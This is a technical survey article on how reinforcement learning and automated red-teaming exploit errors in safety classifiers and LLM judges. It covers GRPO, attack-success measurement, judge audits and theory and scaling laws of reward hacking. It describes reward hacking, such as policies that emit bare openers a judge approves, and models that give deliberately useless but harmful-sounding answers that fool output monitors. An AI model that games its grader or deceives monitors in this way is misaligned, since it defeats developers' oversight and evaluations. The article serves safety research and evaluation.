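# Preventing exploitation of classifier-based graders in AI training and red-teaming

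## Graders, rewards and automated red-teaming

A large language model (LLM) produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. After training the model on large collections of text, developers usually refine it by reinforcement learning. The model in training (the *policy*) writes answers, a second program (the *grader*) gives each answer a score (the *reward*), and an update makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a rule of a few lines or another language model. Developers also use graders in safety testing, where they train one model to write prompts that make another model misbehave, and reward it when it succeeds.

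A grader replaces a human judgement, such as whether an answer would help someone hurt others, and every grader scores some outputs incorrectly. Training can then raise the reward by making the policy produce more of those outputs, which researchers call reward hacking, or exploitation of the grader. Countermeasures include adding other scores to the reward, changing the grader, and limiting how far training can move the policy.

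### One training step

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained two small chat models to respond more safely to harmful requests. At each step, the model receives 32 prompts and writes 8 answers to each. For an answer to a harmful prompt, the grader returns a probability *p* that the answer meaningfully helps to cause harm, and the reward is 1 − *p*. The training algorithm then updates the model, and the next step uses new prompts. A run of 300 steps produces 76,800 answers.

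The update rule in that experiment is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. GRPO compares each answer only with the other answers to the same prompt. If a group of *G* answers earns rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the *advantage* of answer *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in the answer, and a negative one lowers it. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group mean instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this saves memory but usually requires more answers per prompt. The *DeepSeekMath* run sampled 64. The full objective also caps the size of each update and penalizes drift from a fixed reference model.

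Suppose seven of eight answers score 0 and one scores 1. The mean is 0.125, the high scorer gets an advantage of roughly 2.5, and each of the others gets about −0.4. Dividing by the spread gives a rare success a large weight. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, mentions one variant of the method that drops the division and another that discards groups in which every answer has the same reward, since they offer nothing to compare. Neither variant checks whether the high scorer deserved its 1, and the survey notes that "GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives".

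### Two settings with opposite errors

In safety training, the policy is the model that the public will use. The grader scores the policy's own answers and gives safe ones a high reward. Harmful requests made up 40% of the prompts Lee and colleagues used. The rest were borderline or ordinary requests, for which the reward fell as the probability of refusal rose.

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated it with three models. An *attacker* writes a test question, a *target* replies, and a classifier estimates whether the reply is offensive. An attacker with no special training wrote half a million questions, which drew 18,444 offensive replies from a 280-billion-parameter chatbot. The researchers then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, giving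 it a higher reward when the classifier rated the reply as more likely to be offensive. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that a grader counts as successful.

Later systems extend this loop. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) adds a generator that gives the attacker goals, and allows the grader to be an LLM, a fixed rule or a local classifier, depending on the target. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker meant to work against the company's future models too. The attacker's goals include content policy violations and prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker inserts into the material a model reads.

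Both settings can use the same classifier, but the reward points in opposite directions, and so does the error that training can exploit.

| | Safety training | Automated red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | the policy that answers users | the attacker that writes prompts |
| Text that the grader scores | the policy's answer | the target's reply |
| High reward for | harmless text | harmful text |
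| Error that pays | harmful text passes as safe | harmless text counts as harmful |
| Name of the error, for a classifier that detects harm | false negative | false positive |

Gupta and Joshi write about graders of correctness and use *false positive* to mean any wrong answer that earns a reward. Makers of safety classifiers use the same term for harmless text that the classifier flags. The term *wrongly rewarded output* avoids this ambiguity. In either setting, it means an output that scores well but lacks the quality the grader is meant to measure.

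*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the direction matters. The researchers ran eight graders on identical replies from two Llama models under attack. One researcher labelled 1,040 of the replies by hand and found 48 successful attacks. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

| Grader | Harmful replies missed, of 48 | Harmless replies flagged | Share of flags that were wrong |
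|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 40% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 31% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 18% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 78% |

A single accuracy figure would hide how differently Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier err. Llama Guard 3 missed almost no harmful replies, as safety training requires, but it flagged nearly one in three harmless replies as harmful, and an attacker trained with it as the reward would have been rewarded for those. The HarmBench classifier seldom flagged harmless replies but missed close to half of the harmful ones, so it would have given an attacker less to exploit and a policy in safety training much more.

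OpenAI Moderation did badly in both respects. Many of its false alarms occur because it scores the reply without the request and flags refusals that mention bombs. Of 34 harmless replies from the newer Llama model that it flagged, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. An attacker with this grader as its only reward could score well by asking about bombs and being refused.

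These figures are limited because they rest on one person's labels, Llama Guard 3 ran without its usual list of hazard categories, and successful attacks were rare in the sample, which inflates the share of flags that were wrong. The replies were also fixed in advance, and no model had trained against any of the graders, so the counts show only where the graders erred on replies from models that had not learned to exploit them.

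### Kinds of grader

Cost is the main reason for using graders in place of people. *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) automates red-teaming because human testers are expensive and slow. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, two annotators labelled 200 answers from the end of training, a tiny fraction of what a single run produces. Rescoring 4,324 answers with a new version of the automated grader cost 14 US cents.

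Human labels are also an imperfect standard. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) had three annotators label each item in a test set. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.50 on whether a response was harmful and 0.72 on whether it was a refusal. Part of any grader's measured error on harm therefore comes from disagreement among people about what counts as harmful.

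A *safety classifier* is a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, made one by training a general language model with 7 billion parameters on three quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, keeping the rest for evaluation. The classifier's input contains a list of forbidden categories, a conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user or the assistant. Its first output token is "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that token serves as the score. In their example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the reply falls under the category of criminal planning.

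WildGuard labels refusal separately because a harm label doesn't show whether a model refused. If a user asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), a correct answer and a needless refusal are both harmless, so a reward based only on harm would score them the same. The Qwen Team (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, added a third grade, "controversial", for text on which reasonable policies differ, and trained Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million examples. On seven English test sets of responses, the largest Qwen3Guard model averages an F1 score of 83.9, against 79.9 for WildGuard and 70.7 for Llama Guard 3. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful responses that the classifier finds. The comparison slightly favors Qwen3Guard because its average uses the better of two settings on each test set.

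An *LLM judge* is a general language model whose prompt specifies what to assess. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe it as a function of the material and a context of instructions, criteria and examples. It can score one answer, choose between two or rank a list. Developers can change its criterion by rewriting a sentence, which is an advantage over a classifier. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, used this flexibility to give each attack goal its own yes-or-no question, with the probability of "yes" as the score. But the flexibility also makes results less consistent. Using one judge's ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, Wan and colleagues found an attack success rate of 4.6% when they counted 3 or more as a success, and 1.3% when they counted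 only 5.

A *rubric-based verifier* breaks the judgement into a checklist. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues attach weighted criteria to each prompt. An LLM decides whether the policy's answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight that belongs to the criteria met. The checklist makes the grade easier to inspect, but how often a credited criterion has really been met still depends on the quality of the LLM. Measured against the majority vote of three frontier models, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 19.8% of criteria on science questions, and the more expensive GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited 5.5%. The price difference is part of the reason that weak verifiers remain common. Rubrics are also used in red-teaming. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), one LLM writes a rubric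 for each attack goal and a second LLM applies it. In some runs, the second LLM was also the target of the attack.

A *learned reward model* gives an answer a single number as its score, without using written criteria. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers to the same question, with the better one labelled. It suits qualities such as helpfulness that people recognise more easily than they define.

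Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 39 used named classifiers, 35 used LLM judges, 14 searched for refusal phrases and 13 used human annotators, often in combination.

### Primary scores and auxiliary terms

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that LLM judges often agree with people more than 80% of the time, but its own training run shows that such agreement doesn't guarantee a reliable grader. The run trained a policy to answer reasoning questions, using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large general model, to compare each answer with a reference answer and return yes or no. During the run, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had stopped answering the questions and wrote only openers such as "Thought process:" or "Solution", which the judge kept approving. In a separate test on factual and commonsense questions,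 the same judge accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer 67% of the time.

In GRPO, when a question is too hard for the policy, real attempts score 0 and a bare opener may score 1, so the update favours the opener. Once the policy has collapsed to giving openers almost every time, a group no longer contains a real attempt for comparison, and the reward does not move the policy back towards answering.

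A rule that gave no reward to very short answers would have blocked those outputs, though perhaps not longer filler. Such a rule is an *auxiliary term*, a score or penalty added to close off an unwanted way of raising the *primary score*, which measures the main aim. The combined reward is a *composite grade*. In safety training, the primary score measures how safe the answer is, and the auxiliary term usually measures helpfulness, because a policy can earn full marks for safety by refusing every request. The Qwen Team combined their classifier with a learned reward model for this reason.

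Beutel and colleagues combined several reward terms to train their attacker. The primary score measured attack success, in one experiment by averaging an LLM judge's answer and the OpenAI Moderation score. Auxiliary terms rewarded prompts that stayed close to an example attack and differed from the attacker's earlier attempts. The researchers also penalised length, because the attacker could easily make a prompt look different by padding it with arbitrary text. Training can exploit auxiliary terms like any other grader.

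Most of these terms concern the form of the prompt. They do little about the risk that an attacker earns its reward by finding weaknesses in the grader rather than in the target, which Beutel and colleagues call an open problem. For example, a short, fluent and original question about bombs can satisfy every auxiliary term and earn the primary score from a classifier that flags the word "bomb", even if the target politely refuses to answer.

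## What counts as exploiting a grader

A rise in an attacker's score can come from a real weakness in the target or from errors in the grader. Researchers cannot tell which from the score alone, and the two causes need different fixes.

In a *real success*, the output has the quality the developers want, and the grader scores it correctly. In red-teaming, for instance, the target gives usable help with a crime and the grader flags the reply.

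An output *fools the grader* when it scores well despite failing the grader's own criterion. For example, a classifier of harmful replies might wrongly flag a polite refusal as harmful, a mistake that a more accurate classifier would not make.

A grader that applies its definition of a successful attack accurately can still misjudge an output if the definition is wrong. Wan and colleagues describe a model that answered a request for fake news with a joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and added that the story was false. A search for refusal phrases counts this reply as a successful attack because it contains no refusal. The search works as designed, but its criterion wrongly treats the absence of a refusal as harm, and only changing that criterion can correct the error.

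A *degenerate output* is useless in form, such as gibberish or the same refusal given to every request. The term describes the text, not why it scored well. The bare openers in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues were degenerate and also fooled the judge. A blanket refusal is degenerate too, but a safety classifier is correct to label it safe.

A grader wrongly rewards both outputs that fool it and outputs that satisfy a wrong definition. Training exploits the grader when it makes either kind of output more common, even if no one intended it.

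### Four hard cases

GCG, a widely used attack, adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and keeps swapping tokens to make an agreeable reply more likely. The string usually reads as nonsense. Wan and colleagues identified 48 harmful replies by hand, all from GCG attacks. These made up 4.2% of the labelled replies from Llama 2 and 5.0% of those from Llama 3. A red-teaming grader scores the target's reply, so nonsense in the prompt is not evidence that the grader erred. These attacks succeeded because the target's safety training fails on inputs that no ordinary user would type. Developers may still prefer readable prompts, and a fluency term would push the attacker towards them, but it would also withhold reward from some real successes.

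The reverse case is a reply that looks like a success but is useless. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2026) found that some leading models answer malicious requests with text that sounds harmful but is subtly wrong or otherwise harmless in practice. The tendency varied unpredictably, even within one model family, and had no apparent cause, though more capable models were better at it. These answers fooled every output-based monitor tested, so an attacker trained against such a model could be rewarded for eliciting answers that nobody could use to cause harm. Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, reliably detected the false answers, but red-teamers can use them only with access to the target's internals.

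Whether a false answer fools a grader depends on the grader's criterion. Wan and colleagues distinguish *instruction compliance* (the model did what the request asked) from *harmful consequence* (the output could cause harm). Their own labelling rules use both. A reply that gave steps for weapons or hacking counted as harmful even if the steps would not work, while fake news had to be plausible enough to do harm. StrongREJECT, one of six graders that Mu (2026) compares in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, gives refusals zero and rates other replies for how convincing and specific they are, so a false recipe can score well. If researchers want to know about consequences, the fault then lies in how the criterion is defined. Consequences are also harder to check. Wan and colleagues observe that an annotator who can program can tell whether code would run, but may accept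 an invented claim about an unfamiliar country.

A policy that refuses every request gets the highest score from a safety classifier, and that score is correct because a refusal gives no help to someone planning harm. A better classifier would give the same score, so this behavior is not evidence that the classifier is easy to fool. The problem is that the reward omits helpfulness, and the developers need to add a term for it.

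The last case is an attacker that repeats one effective prompt a thousand times. In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained an attacker against Gemma-2b-it, a small chat model, using REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method. The attacker converged on almost identical prompts, and Llama Guard classified 98.45% of them as successful. The researchers then sent the same prompts to ten other models. The success rate was zero on nine of them and 90.81% on the tenth, a Mistral model.

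Llama Guard scored each prompt together with the reply. If the wording of the prompt had been enough to trigger a false alarm, the score should have stayed high on every model. The zeros indicate that it must have depended on what Gemma and Mistral wrote back. Without human labels for those replies, a false alarm remains possible, but it is more likely that the attacker found one real weakness, which was counted a thousand times in the success rate.

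Here the individual outputs may all be real successes even though the collection has little variety. A grader that scores attempts one at a time cannot detect this. The repetition also made the results less useful for fixing the target model. Lee, Kim and colleagues trained several copies of Gemma, each to refuse the prompts from a different attacker. The copy trained on the REINFORCE prompts still failed on 81% of prompts from the researchers' own, more varied attacker. The copy trained on the varied prompts failed on less than 4%, but the comparison favors this copy because its training and test prompts came from the same attacker.

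### Mistakes and mismatched definitions

The same paper contains an early example of researchers catching exploitation by changing the classifier. For targets with safety training, Lee, Kim and colleagues normally used Llama Guard as the reward. In one experiment against Llama-2-7b-chat, they replaced it with an older hate-speech classifier based on RoBERTa. The paper prints four resulting prompts, most of which ask for violence against invented groups. Llama 2 refused all four. The RoBERTa classifier rated the exchanges between 0.72 and 0.96 for toxicity, while Llama Guard rated them between 0.00 and 0.02. Each refusal named the violence or ideology that the model declined to support, which may have raised the RoBERTa score.

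Four examples don't establish how often this happened, and the paper gives no overall rate. It does report the same problem with two other ways of training the attacker. The researchers kept the RoBERTa classifier for GPT-2 and Dolly, older targets with little or no safety training, which presumably produced few refusals for it to misread. An error of this kind may do no damage until the target changes. Using Llama Guard as the reward reduced the problem, but Llama Guard then supplied both the reward and the reported success rate, with no held-out judge to check for its errors.

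A hate-speech classifier also measures something narrower than harm, so this case combines mistakes with a mismatched definition. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, OpenAI Moderation missed 35 harmful replies, 23 of which answered requests for misinformation, a category the grader lacks. Those 23 misses reflect the mismatched definition. The grader also made mistakes by its own definition when it flagged refusals that mention bombs.

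Both kinds of error can reverse a conclusion about which model is safer. Under the HarmBench classifier, the GCG attack succeeded on 4.4% of requests to Llama 2 and 1.9% of requests to Llama 3. Under OpenAI Moderation, the figures were 3.5% and 7.7%. The human labels showed little difference between the models. Most of the HarmBench gap came from misinformation that the classifier missed, and most of the OpenAI Moderation gap came from refusals that it flagged. Researchers seldom state which definition of harm they want. Only 5 of the 76 papers in the review by Wan and colleagues developed their own, and 23 gave none.

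Rewriting an LLM judge's prompt is a less effective way to correct a mismatched definition of safety than it appears. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges, mainly on whether users' requests were safe. Accuracy hardly changed when they removed the definition from the prompt, which suggests that the judges already applied something close to it. They then tried different rules. One version classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classed every mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even a request for resources on self-harm. On a set of 779 items in four languages, the new rules should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed about 5%.

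General trouble following instructions does not explain this. When the researchers kept the rules but asked for "class 1" or "class 2", without mentioning safety, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. Most judges also managed an absurd rule under which only ball sports were unsafe, though a few got between 15% and 45% wrong on requests that were dangerous by ordinary standards but allowed under that rule.

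A developer who trains a policy with such a judge may therefore reward a definition of safety that is not in the judge's prompt. Rewriting the prompt may not fix this problem, and comparing the judge's verdicts with ordinary human labels will not reveal it if those labels also follow the conventional definition.

### An audit of judges under attack

The most pessimistic measurements of judges come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of four of them: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and sent them to four models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They used five attack methods:

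- Direct prompting sends the request unchanged, several times.
- GCG adds a string of optimised tokens.
- GCG-REINFORCE does the same but uses a judge's scores to guide the search.
- PAIR has another language model rewrite the prompt after each attempt.
- Best-of-N makes random changes to the characters of the request, up to 10,000 times, and keeps the output that a judge rates as most harmful.

A version of StrongREJECT scored every output, and people labelled only the 6,642 it rated as harmful. Annotators rated compliance from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted 3 or more as harmful, so malicious code that would not run could still count.

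The researchers then tested the four judges on a subset in which half the outputs for each attack and model were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. The paper gives two figures for the average accuracy over all judges, 53% and 57%. A different cutoff would not have helped much. For JailJudge on Llama's outputs, the chance that a harmful output scored higher than a harmless one ranged from 0.64 under GCG to 0.48 under GCG-REINFORCE, where 0.5 is chance.

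The audit gives clearer evidence that the judges are weak than that attacks learn to exploit them. GCG-REINFORCE uses a judge's scores most directly, so the lowest figure is consistent with its search exploiting judges. But the HarmBench classifier also did badly on direct prompting, which involves no search. The audit also tracked several attacks as their searches progressed. If the attacks were exploiting the judges, scores should have risen while harm stayed flat. Human ratings of harm did stay roughly flat, but judge scores did not rise consistently.

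The filter also makes chance-level accuracy less surprising. A judge that always agreed with StrongREJECT would flag every output in the balanced subset and be right exactly half the time, even if both rarely erred on ordinary outputs. The JailJudge result is harder to attribute to the filter because it depends on how the judge ranks outputs, not on its threshold for flagging them.

It is unclear how often StrongREJECT itself was wrong. The paper reports 1,437 harmful outputs (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but the counts imply the reverse percentages. It also reports that the number of outputs falls at each level from 1 to 5. If so, the harmful outputs, which are those at levels 3 to 5, can make up at most 60% of the total, which favours the counts. The counts would mean that most of StrongREJECT's alarms were false, and the percentages that most were right, so neither share is safe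 to quote.

Accuracy was much higher in other tests. Mu ran six graders on two sets of human-labelled replies. The best was JADES, which breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. It was right 92.3% of the time on one set and 95.2% on the other. The second set contained no refusals, so a lack of easy refusals cannot alone explain the audit's near-chance results. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 model outputs. All of these studies include the HarmBench classifier, whose accuracy depends heavily on the sample.

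| Source | Replies in the sample | Accuracy of the HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 1,040 replies to GCG attacks, 48 of them harmful | 97% |
| *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* | 596 outputs | 90% |
| Mu | 400 replies to five attacks, including refusals | 88% |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | replies to direct prompting that StrongREJECT had rated harmful, half of them harmful | 45% to 58% for two targets |

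The 97% figure, calculated from the study's error counts, is only two points above the 95% that a grader would have scored by calling everything harmless. The low figures come from a harder task, in which a second grader must find the first grader's mistakes among outputs the first has already selected. Reinforcement learning creates a similar situation because it also favours outputs that a grader scores highly.

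Adding more judges did not solve the problem in the audit, because the judges tended to be wrong about the same outputs. When all the other judges got an output wrong, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%. For some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were still often wrong.

### How sampling collects errors

Standard practice counts an attack on a request as successful if the judge flags any of the outputs. This makes the number of attempts important even when the attacker never sees the judge's scores. If a judge wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless outputs, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* harmless outputs is

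1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

The lowest false positive rate Mu measured was 3.9%. At that rate, a grader is more likely than not to flag at least one of 20 harmless outputs.

Best-of-N can make thousands of attempts. Suppose a target produces a harmful output once in 10,000 tries, and a judge wrongly flags only one harmless output in 1,000. Ten thousand tries will yield about one harmful output and ten false alarms. The judge will almost certainly flag at least one output, but a flagged output has only about a 9% chance of being harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* calls this *implicit judge hacking*, and calls it *explicit* when the judge's scores guide the search. No one sets out to exploit the judge in either case.

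The audit recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each request before counting a success. If each flagged output has a 40% chance of being harmful and errors are independent, five flagged outputs will include at least one harmful one 92% of the time. That probability would be lower if the outputs repeat the same misleading pattern.

### Correcting a reported success rate

The audit also adjusts success rates for false alarms. A judge's *precision* is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, and the corrected rate is

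corrected attack success rate = reported rate × precision.

If a judge flags 50 of 100 attempts and its precision is 0.4, the reported attack success rate is 50% and the corrected rate is 20%. The correction can change the ranking of attacks. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest reported rate and the lowest corrected one.

The calculation removes false alarms but does not add the harmful outputs that the judge missed. To get the true rate, researchers divide the corrected rate by *recall*, the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags. With a recall of 0.5 in the example, the judge flagged 20 harmful outputs and missed another 20, so the true rate is 40%.

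*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* measured both quantities. The last two columns below apply its figures to an imaginary attack with a reported success rate of 4%.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Corrected for precision | Also corrected for recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.810 | 0.648 | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.940 | 0.174 | 3.8% | 22% |
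| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3.6% | 60% |

All four have similar precision, and the two Qwen models have the highest. But the Qwen models missed most of the harm, so an attack that seemed to fail could have succeeded most of the time.

A judge's precision and recall can vary with the outputs it grades. The HarmBench classifier found 97% of the harmful outputs in this test but only 27 of the 48 in the study by Wan and colleagues. Researchers therefore have to estimate both quantities on outputs from the attack they are studying. To estimate recall, people must label some of the outputs that the judge passed as harmless. The audit skipped these because most attempts fail and labeling them would have used up its budget. If only one passed output in 1,000 is harmful, annotators must read an average of 1,000 outputs to find each miss.

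## Why training finds a grader's errors

Repeated sampling turns up a grader's errors by chance, and reinforcement learning can also make them more common. The argument that training will exploit a learned grader runs as follows:

1. Every learned grader wrongly rewards some outputs.
2. Training makes rewarded outputs more likely.
3. The policy can produce the wrongly rewarded outputs.
4. So training will exploit the grader.

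Each premise is roughly true, but the conclusion doesn't follow without knowing how often the policy writes a given kind of answer and how many answers the run includes. If a policy writes a certain kind of gibberish once in a million answers, a run of 76,800 answers will probably never contain it.

### Every learned grader wrongly rewards some outputs

*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar et al., 2022) describes three causes of a grader's errors. Random noise in the labels can make an irrelevant feature look like a sign of quality. A feature can also accompany good text in the training data without making it good. Finally, a policy in training can start to produce kinds of text that were absent from the grader's training data. A grader with any of these faults can still do well on held-out examples of its own data, so an ordinary accuracy test may not reveal the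 fault.

A few wrong scores would do no harm if no change in the policy could raise the average score and make the outputs worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when that is possible. They compare the true reward with the proxy that training uses. Write *J*₁(π) for the average true reward of a policy π, and *J*₂(π) for its average proxy reward. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

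*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

Moving from π′ to π then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room has a true value of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, 1 to 0, when the true values are 1 and 2. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no cleaning plan scores higher than a plan with a greater true value, even though cleaning the kitchen earns no reward.

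This proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time, at random, earns a proxy reward of only 0.5 but a true reward of 1.5.

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this point. It applies to any set of policies that contains an *open set*, meaning a group in which any policy's action probabilities can change slightly in any direction and the resulting policy is still in the group. Every pair of rewards is then hackable, unless one of them gives all policies the same score or both rank the policies identically. Restricting the set to policies with near-best scores does not prevent this, because the restricted set also contains an open set.

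For a finite set of policies, by contrast, some imperfect proxy is neither constant nor hackable, whatever the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives the theorem on open sets from a more general theory and adds a missing condition to the theorem on finite sets. Under that condition, the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. These counts record how often each policy takes each action in each situation.

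How well the theorem supports the first premise depends on what kind of set a language model's policies form. Strictly speaking, that set is finite and contains no open set. The situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, so an open set would require being able to adjust the probabilities after every possible text independently. A model with a few billion parameters has far fewer parameters than there are ten-token texts. Computers also store parameters with limited precision, which makes the set finite, so some imperfect but unhackable grader exists. However, Skalse and colleagues construct such a grader by starting from the true reward, which developers do not have. A classifier trained on labelled examples is very unlikely to be such a grader by luck.

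The theorem is therefore a good reason not to assume that an imperfect grader is harmless, but it does not prove that any particular grader is hackable or that training will ever move from the better policy to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) proposed a definition closer to practice, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. The definition applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. Under this definition, a run in which the score rises while quality stays flat does not count as hacking, although the score has become misleading.

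### Training makes rewarded outputs more likely

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the first careful measurements of how quality changes as a policy trains against an imperfect grader. Human labels at every step would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its preferences between pairs of answers, and then optimised a policy against each proxy. The proxy's score kept rising during optimisation, while the score from the large model, which they call the gold score, rose at first and then fell.

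For reinforcement learning, the gold score *R* fits the formula

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*).

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The constants α and β are fitted to the results. The gain peaks where the slope is zero, at log *d* = α/β − 1, and falls back to zero when *d* reaches 2.7 times its value at the peak.

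Best-of-*n* sampling draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. When it is the optimiser, the gold score follows a different curve, *d*(α − β*d*). The researchers chose this formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it up to *n* = 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall after the peak mainly to text unlike the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

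*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of training data. With *M* labelled comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

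√min(log *M*, *K*).

The gain therefore grows very slowly with more labels. If data is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to about the fourth power, so a developer with 1,000 would need a trillion. The distance a policy can usefully move from its starting point also grows only with log *M*. The derivation assumes that the quality of answers varies like independent draws from a bell curve, but the formula also fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons.

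These results confirm that optimisation amplifies a grader's errors along with its correct judgements. But the curves describe the average effect of all the errors and don't show which ones a policy will find. They also come from policies too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that the pattern might not hold for more capable policies.

### Which errors the policy finds

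A list of a judge's weaknesses is a poor guide to what training will exploit. Huang and colleagues had tested a judge that often accepted nonsense but came through training unexploited, while a more accurate judge built from it did not. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, explain such cases with two quantities. A pattern's *propensity* is the share of the policy's answers that consist of it, and its false-positive rate is the share of those answers that the judge wrongly accepts. Their product, multiplied by the number of answers in a training step, is the pattern's *exposure*:

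exposure = answers per step × propensity × false-positive rate.

Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step, 4% of them contain only an opening brace, and the judge accepts 60% of those. The exposure is 256 × 0.04 × 0.60, or about 6 wrongly rewarded answers per step. If the judge always accepts a pattern but the policy writes it only once in 1,000 answers, the exposure is about 0.26.

Lyu and colleagues tested the idea by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. An LLM judge compared each answer with the correct one and supplied the only reward. They studied 14 patterns, including random characters, openers such as "Thought process:" with nothing after them, and unsupported claims that the answer is correct. Without intervention, the model produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers.

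The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy before each run on 2,000 examples, mostly its own correct answers. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They rotated these percentages across three starting policies, so that the patterns a judge accepted most readily were not always the ones the policy wrote most often. They then measured propensity and false-positive rates and recorded the exposures before training began.

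The 36 main runs used seven judges and lasted 300 steps each. A pattern counted as exploited once the rate of wrong answers that fit the pattern and that the judge accepted had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests. This happened in 12 runs. The pattern exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in 6 and the highest propensity in 2. In 5 of the 12, it had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

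No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. On the curve fitted to the main runs, it starts near step 138 for an exposure of 2 and near step 43 for the exposure of 6 in the example above.

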